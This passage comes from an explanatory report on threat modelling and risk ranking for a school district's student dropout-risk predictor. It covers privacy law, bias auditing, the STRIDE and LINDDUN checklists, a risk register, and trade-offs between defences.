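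The district could still use one data-flow diagram for both documents and number the threats so that both can cite them. It should also show the draft to some families. The GDPR encourages controllers to seek the views of the people affected where appropriate, and a parent may think of a danger that an engineer would miss.

From December 2027, the AI Act will also require public schools that use a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights, though they can build on their GDPR assessment. None of the US federal laws described here requires any of these documents for an ordinary school predictor.

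### Lawful uses that still do harm

Under FERPA, a school largely decides which officials have a legitimate educational interest. A counselor who uses a dropout score to arrange tutoring has such an interest, and a principal who uses it to send a student to a separate classroom most likely does too. Racine's use of scores for its "Violence Free Zone" might therefore have complied with FERPA. American civil rights law could still apply if the scores led to discrimination, but families would have to know about the scores to complain.

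The GDPR is stricter about new purposes, because a controller may not use data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting it. A school could still announce a broad set of purposes at the start. Data-protection law also gives little help to a student who falls just below the cutoff for tutoring if the record is accurate and the model is lawful.

A threat model that took its list of adversaries from the law would leave out people who have permission to use the data but could still do harm with it. The district can avoid this by listing harmful uses as well as unauthorized users, and making someone responsible for each. For example, the head of counseling might have to approve any new use of the scores.

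### Deleting the data needed to check for bias

Privacy law also encourages schools to collect and keep less data. This limits what a thief can take, but it can also remove evidence of unfairness. In the example of two groups of 1,000 students, the false positive rates were 6.6% and 29.6%. If the district deletes the field that records each student's group, it can calculate only the combined rate of 17.4% (300 of 1,725), which doesn't show the gap. Wisconsin's staff could find their 42-point gap because the state had recorded students' race.

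Deletion deadlines can have the same effect. The Edmodo order required the company to delete children's data within a year of the end of its contract with a school, unless the school asked for a different period. If a school dropped a vendor when its students were in seventh grade, the vendor would delete their records years before anyone knew who had graduated. The school would have to ask for an extension, or take a copy of the old scores, to find out how accurate the predictions had been.

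The GDPR treats data on ethnicity and health, including many disabilities, as special categories that organizations may not normally process. Sex and family income are not special categories, so a college could measure a gap between men and women more easily than one between ethnic groups.

The July 2026 changes to the AI Act eased this problem. A new Article 4a lets suppliers and users of AI systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organization must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also protect the data with measures such as pseudonymization, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

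Another condition forbids passing the data to other parties or letting them access it. This reduces the chance of a leak, but a school therefore can't use Article 4a to give the records to an independent researcher. The school or its vendor would have to do the check itself, and both have reasons to prefer a reassuring result. The permission also doesn't help where schools have never recorded ethnicity.

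A district could keep counts instead of records. Checking the two groups takes only eight numbers: for each group, how many students the model flagged and did not flag, and how many of each graduated. The district could calculate these and then delete the field. It would have to suppress or merge very small groups, since a count of one can identify a student. These counts also describe only one cutoff, so a district that might change its cutoff should save the counts for each band of scores before deleting anything.

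## Ranking the threats and choosing between defences

A school district has limited staff and money for protecting its risk predictor, so it has to decide which threats to deal with first. Some defences weaken others, and ranking the threats helps settle those conflicts.

### Checklists for finding threats

Analysts usually draw how data move through a system, then take each part of the drawing and work through a checklist of what could go wrong there. The best-known security checklist is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, described for Microsoft's product teams. Its six letters stand for six types of threat, shown here with examples from the invented district:

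- *Spoofing*: a student logs in as the attendance clerk.
- *Tampering*: somebody deletes absences.
- *Repudiation*: a clerk denies making an edit, and a shared login leaves no proof.
- *Information disclosure*: one family sees another child's score.
- *Denial of service*: the dashboard goes down in the week when the school assigns tutors.
- *Elevation of privilege*: an account that should only read grades gains the power to change them.

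A version for AI, *STRIDE-AI* (2026), extends tampering to the contamination of training data.

LINDDUN is a similar checklist for privacy. *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines its seven types of threat: linking data about a person, identifying them, proving that they did something (non-repudiation), detecting their involvement, disclosing or collecting too much data, leaving them unaware of what happens to it, and failing to follow good practice or the law. Proof of who did something is a defence under STRIDE, and a log that ties an edit to a clerk does protect students. Under LINDDUN such proof can be a threat, for example if a log ties an anonymous plea for help to a student.

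MITRE ATLAS is a catalog of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, run by the American nonprofit MITRE. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates it monthly and has expanded its coverage of AI agents and language models. The added coverage matters little for a formula with three features. Users can filter techniques by maturity, which is the strength of the evidence that a technique works. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in research, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A higher rating is not necessarily evidence about schools, since the cases behind it may come from other industries.

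### What the checklists miss about decisions

Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on system resources, such as files. This definition includes accidents, but it omits harm to a student whom the school wrongly places in an easier math course, because a student is not a system resource. A clerk who deletes absences as a favor is misusing privileges, which Kohnfelder and Garg list among the problems that software alone cannot solve.

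LINDDUN comes closer because it starts from the people in the data, so it would prompt the district to ask whether families know about the flags. But AEPD found that LINDDUN concentrates on technical threats and may not fully address people's rights and freedoms. The agency's own checklist adds four types, including *inaccuracy* (poor data that may lead to wrong decisions) and *exclusion* (failing to serve someone adequately, on purpose or not). Exclusion fits the 400 students whom the invented district's model misses. Inaccuracy doesn't fit as well for the 900 it wrongly flags, because their records may be accurate.

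ATLAS has an entry for harm outside the system, which MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms* reproduces. It covers harm to users and the public only where an adversary causes it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists six mechanisms, and three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an organization integrates the AI into its work. For example, a counselor approving every flag is a failure of oversight that no attack catalog would include.

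### Guidance for schools

No education department or vendor seems to have published a threat model for student-risk predictors, though some may keep one private. The closest match is probably *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), which catalogs and rates attacks on language models used in education.

Official guidance covers either security or the proper use of predictions. *Performing threat modelling*, from England's Department for Education (DfE), requires teams that build the department's digital services to model threats before a service leaves its early test phases, and recommends that people who did not create the threat model check it. The department's draft template, *Threat modelling policy (Secure by Design)*, calls for a yearly review. Neither page mentions predictors. In the United States, the federal student-privacy center offers schools training that includes threat modeling,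 according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Request PTAC Training or Technical Assistance*. On the use of predictions, New America (2020) advises colleges on avoiding bias and intervening with care, and Wisconsin DPI tells schools to treat early-warning results as signals, "never determinations".

Schools lack the kind of official threat model that NIST has produced for genomic data. NIST's *Question 2* applies LINDDUN to that data step by step. When a laboratory sends a sample to a technician known for work on one disease, the analysts conclude that this could link the sample to the disease, and they give reasons for dismissing the other threat types. In much the same way, a school that sends a student's name to its dropout-prevention tutor reveals that the student was flagged.

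### Rating a threat

A *risk register* is a table that lists each threat with its rating, owner and response. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) recommends describing each risk as a cause and its effects. An entry might read, "A clerk with normal editing rights deletes six absences before scoring, so a student at risk is not flagged and loses a tutoring place," because "attendance tampering" alone is too vague.

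In NIST's template, exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. The register below rates both from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 5 means the threat occurs every year, 4 once in two to five years, 3 once in five to 20 years, 2 once in 20 to 100 years, and 1 less often. An impact of 1 is a nuisance, 3 means that some students lose useful help or a course place, and 5 means lasting harm to many students or grave harm to a few.

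The results depend on who does the rating. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) found that participants' concern about attacks on machine learning was related to whether they had a cybersecurity background. In DREAD, an older scoring method that *Securing Educational LLMs* uses, raters score each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* calls DREAD a poor way to rank problems and lists consistency between raters as a property that a good system might have. The district could check for consistency by having a counselor and a network administrator rate the threats separately, then discussing any ratings that differ by two or more.

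### The register

The invented district trains and runs its own model but buys its student information system from a vendor. Teachers and counselors see the flags, which the school uses for tutoring and sometimes for course placement. "E" marks a rating based on evidence from education, and "J" marks one based on judgment.

| Threat | Actor and route | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
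| Over-trusted flags | Well-meaning staff treat a flag as a fact | 5 (E) | 3 (J) | 15 |
| Database breach | A criminal uses a vendor's support login | 3 (E) | 5 (E) | 15 |
| Reuse by another agency | Police or another authority obtain the scores from the district | 2 (J) | 5 (E) | 10 |
| Flipped labels | A school records dropouts as transfers | 3 (J) | 3 (J) | 9 |
| Altered attendance | A clerk, or a student with a clerk's password, edits a record | 4 (J) | 2 (J) | 8 |
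| Vendor failure | A faulty update or a closure corrupts or cuts off the records | 3 (J) | 2 (J) | 6 |
| Copied model | A counselor works out the formula from scores | 3 (J) | 1 (J) | 3 |
| Membership inference | Someone with a leaked file tests it against the model | 1 (E) | 1 (J) | 1 |

| Threat | Who suffers | How the district would notice | First control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusted flags | Students flagged wrongly and students missed | Staff almost never overrule a flag | Require other evidence before any decision that could hold a student back |
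| Database breach | Current and former students, families and staff | An alert about a bulk export, or a ransom demand | A second proof of identity for every remote login, including the vendor's |
| Reuse by another agency | The students on the list and their families | A log of requests and exports, or a news report | One named person approves each new use |
| Flipped labels | Students at risk in later classes | A sudden fall in one school's non-graduation rate | Evidence for every transfer |
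| Altered attendance | The student who loses help, or one whom a false flag displaces | The edit log and teachers' attendance sheets | A second person reviews late edits |
| Vendor failure | Students waiting for help | Missing or implausible scores | A simple attendance rule in reserve |
| Copied model | The district, and students if someone uses the copy to alter records | Probably not at all | Publish the formula |
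| Membership inference | Former students | Probably not at all | Use a model that stores no student records |

Only five of the 16 ratings rest on education evidence, and those are approximate. The PowerSchool and Illuminate breaches show that large thefts of student data happen, but they don't show how often a single district should expect one. Wisconsin's red labels were wrong more often than right and few staff had training, but nobody has measured how much harm the wrong labels did. Attacks on models trained on public student data did little better than guessing, which supports the low likelihood rating for membership inference.

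Reuse by another agency is especially hard to rate. Pasco County, where the sheriff had access to students' risk scores, shows how serious it can be. *Communicating Threat* (2025), a case study from Virginia Tech, describes Florida districts that used early warning data to look for threats to school safety. The ACLU (2025) reports that federal immigration authorities and congressional committees were among those that sought student records in the first 100 days of the Trump administration. Those requests were for student records generally, and it is unclear whether any agency has asked for risk scores since the Pasco County sheriff lost access to them. If the district raised the likelihood from 2 to 3, this threat would move from third place to a tie for first.

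### Breaking the tie

Exposure is only a rough guide to priority, because the ratings are bands and a threat that scores 15 is not five times as bad as one that scores 3. It also gives the same top score to a rare, severe event and a milder one that happens every year. NIST warns that a moderate event that recurs every week can be a bigger risk than a rare major one, and suggests converting losses to a yearly figure.

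Suppose a breach exposes the records of all 10,000 students once in ten years, an average of 1,000 students a year. Suppose also that each year staff put 5% of the 900 wrongly flagged students, or 45 students, in an easier course. The breach is the greater risk only if one wrong placement does less harm than exposing the records of about 22 students (1,000/45).

That is a value judgment on which reasonable people will disagree. A leaked home address could put a child in danger from a violent parent, but most leaked records may never lead to visible harm. The 5% is only an assumption, but the district can check it by counting how many flagged students it moves to easier courses.

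### How the order changes

The table shows how exposure changes in three other settings. The new figures are all judgments.

| Threat | Invented district | Scores decide money | Shared vendor product | Only counselors see scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusted flags | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Database breach | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse by another agency | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Flipped labels | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
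| Altered attendance | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Vendor failure | 6 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Copied model | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Membership inference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If scores decide how much funding schools get, as in Nevada, altered attendance moves from fifth place to first. Its severity rises from 2 to 4, because a school that changes 50 records can take a large sum from other schools. Its likelihood stays at 4 because the incentive is strong, although there is no documented case of a Nevada school altering attendance. At a likelihood of 3, it would rank third. A copied model also becomes a more serious threat, because a school could use it to find which records are worth changing.

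With a shared vendor product, a breach is more likely because more people hold logins that reach the data. Another agency could ask one company for scores instead of approaching hundreds of districts. Vendor failure is more severe because the district has no model of its own. With so many schools, someone will almost certainly flip labels, but this does less damage because 200 false labels are only 0.02% of the total if the vendor trains on a million students.

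Schools and districts that use a shared product still have to deal with flags being trusted too much. Infinite Campus' *Responsible Data Use and Transparency* leaves the school or district responsible for any action based on the company's scores.

Restricting the scores to counselors mainly reduces the harm from flags, because teachers can't lower their expectations of a student over a label they never see. It does nothing about a breach and barely affects altered attendance, because a clerk who changes the records as a favor to a family doesn't need to know the score.

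### Defenses that conflict

When two defences conflict, a district should usually favour the one that protects against the higher-ranked threat. In the invented district, over-trusted flags rank far above a copied model or membership inference, so equal error rates, explanations and appeals should generally come before hiding the model. Collecting less data is harder to judge because it reduces the damage from a breach, which ranks as high as over-trusted flags.

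Differential privacy adds noise during training, which can make errors less equal between groups, as it did for men and women in Meng and colleagues' tests. The invented district would gain almost nothing in return, because it is hardly a secret which students are in its training data.

A college that trains a model on its 100 counseling students has sensitive information to protect. It could first restrict access so that staff see flags only for current students and nobody can submit a made-up record. This makes the attack much harder without changing any student's score. If the college needs to share the model, it should train versions with and without noise and compare the errors for each group. With only 100 students, though, it might have too few in each group to detect a difference between groups, and the safest choice may be not to share the model.

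**Explanations versus copying.** Infinite Campus shows staff the factors that contributed to each score. Listing the factors reveals little about a model, but showing exactly how much each one contributed would reveal most of the invented district's formula. The district can accept this because it loses little if someone copies the formula. It could record in its register that it tolerates copying, as the college in an example from NIST's guidance tolerates losing up to 10% of students' laptops if they hold no sensitive data.

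The conflict is more serious where scores determine funding. A state could show staff only the main reasons for a score until the annual count, then release how much each reason contributed, when altering a record can no longer affect that year's payment. Those figures would still help someone plan alterations for the next year, though less so if the vendor has updated the model by then.

Collecting less data can conflict with checking for bias. Infinite Campus says it excludes race, ethnicity and gender from its model and also tests for bias. It can do both only if someone holds those fields, or a substitute for them, outside the model. Wisconsin DPI likewise asks schools to collect only the fields they need and to review how a model treats protected groups.

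American districts generally record race and sex for official reporting, so deleting the fields from the training file would not keep them from a thief who copies the student information system. The district can limit the extra risk by keeping each student's flag and group in a separate table, under a random code instead of a name. Only one or two people should hold the key that links the codes to students. For flags issued in the fall of 2026, the district would need to keep the table until the summer of 2029, when those people would use the key to add the graduation outcomes and count the errors in each group. They would then delete the table, because keeping it longer would add risk for no benefit.

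**Secrecy versus appeals.** New America's *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor* warns colleges that some vendors consider their models proprietary. A district that buys such a model may have to defend a score it cannot explain.

A district can partly solve this by requiring the vendor to recalculate a score whenever a family corrects a record. Suppose a student with one failed course has 18 recorded absences, and the family proves that six are false. The recalculated score falls from 0.27 to 0.17 and the flag is removed, so the family wins its appeal without seeing the formula. A vendor that wants to protect its formula can report only whether the flag remains, instead of both scores.

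Recalculating a score helps only when the inputs are wrong. A family who thinks a suspension counts for too much would still have nothing to examine. Before signing a contract, the district could insist on seeing the features and the error rates for each group, and it could share this information with families. If the vendor refuses, the district should not use the score for any decision that a family might reasonably want to appeal.

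### Making no individual scores

The district could also stop scoring students and direct extra help to whole schools, based on data such as attendance and past graduation rates. This would remove two of the eight threats, because there would be no student-level model to copy or to test for membership. It would also remove the red labels beside students' names, which carry false authority, and the risk scores that agencies could otherwise obtain.

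A fixed attendance rule would not have the same effect, because staff could still over-trust the label it gives a student who misses a tenth of the year.

The threat of a database breach would be just as severe, because the district needs its student information system with or without a predictor. Another agency could still ask for the raw records and build its own list. Pasco County's sheriff used simple rules, so not having a trained model would hardly have been an obstacle. Vendor failure would do less damage, because the district would need only a few averages for each school once a year.

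Flipped labels might become a more serious threat, because a school that hid its dropouts could lose support for all its students. Struggling students at successful schools would also be easier to overlook.

Staff would still have to decide which students within each school to call or tutor, and they would often rely on their own impressions. A teacher's hunch that a student will drop out can be as wrong or biased as a score. It usually leaves no record, so nobody could calculate how often such hunches were wrong or which students they harmed.
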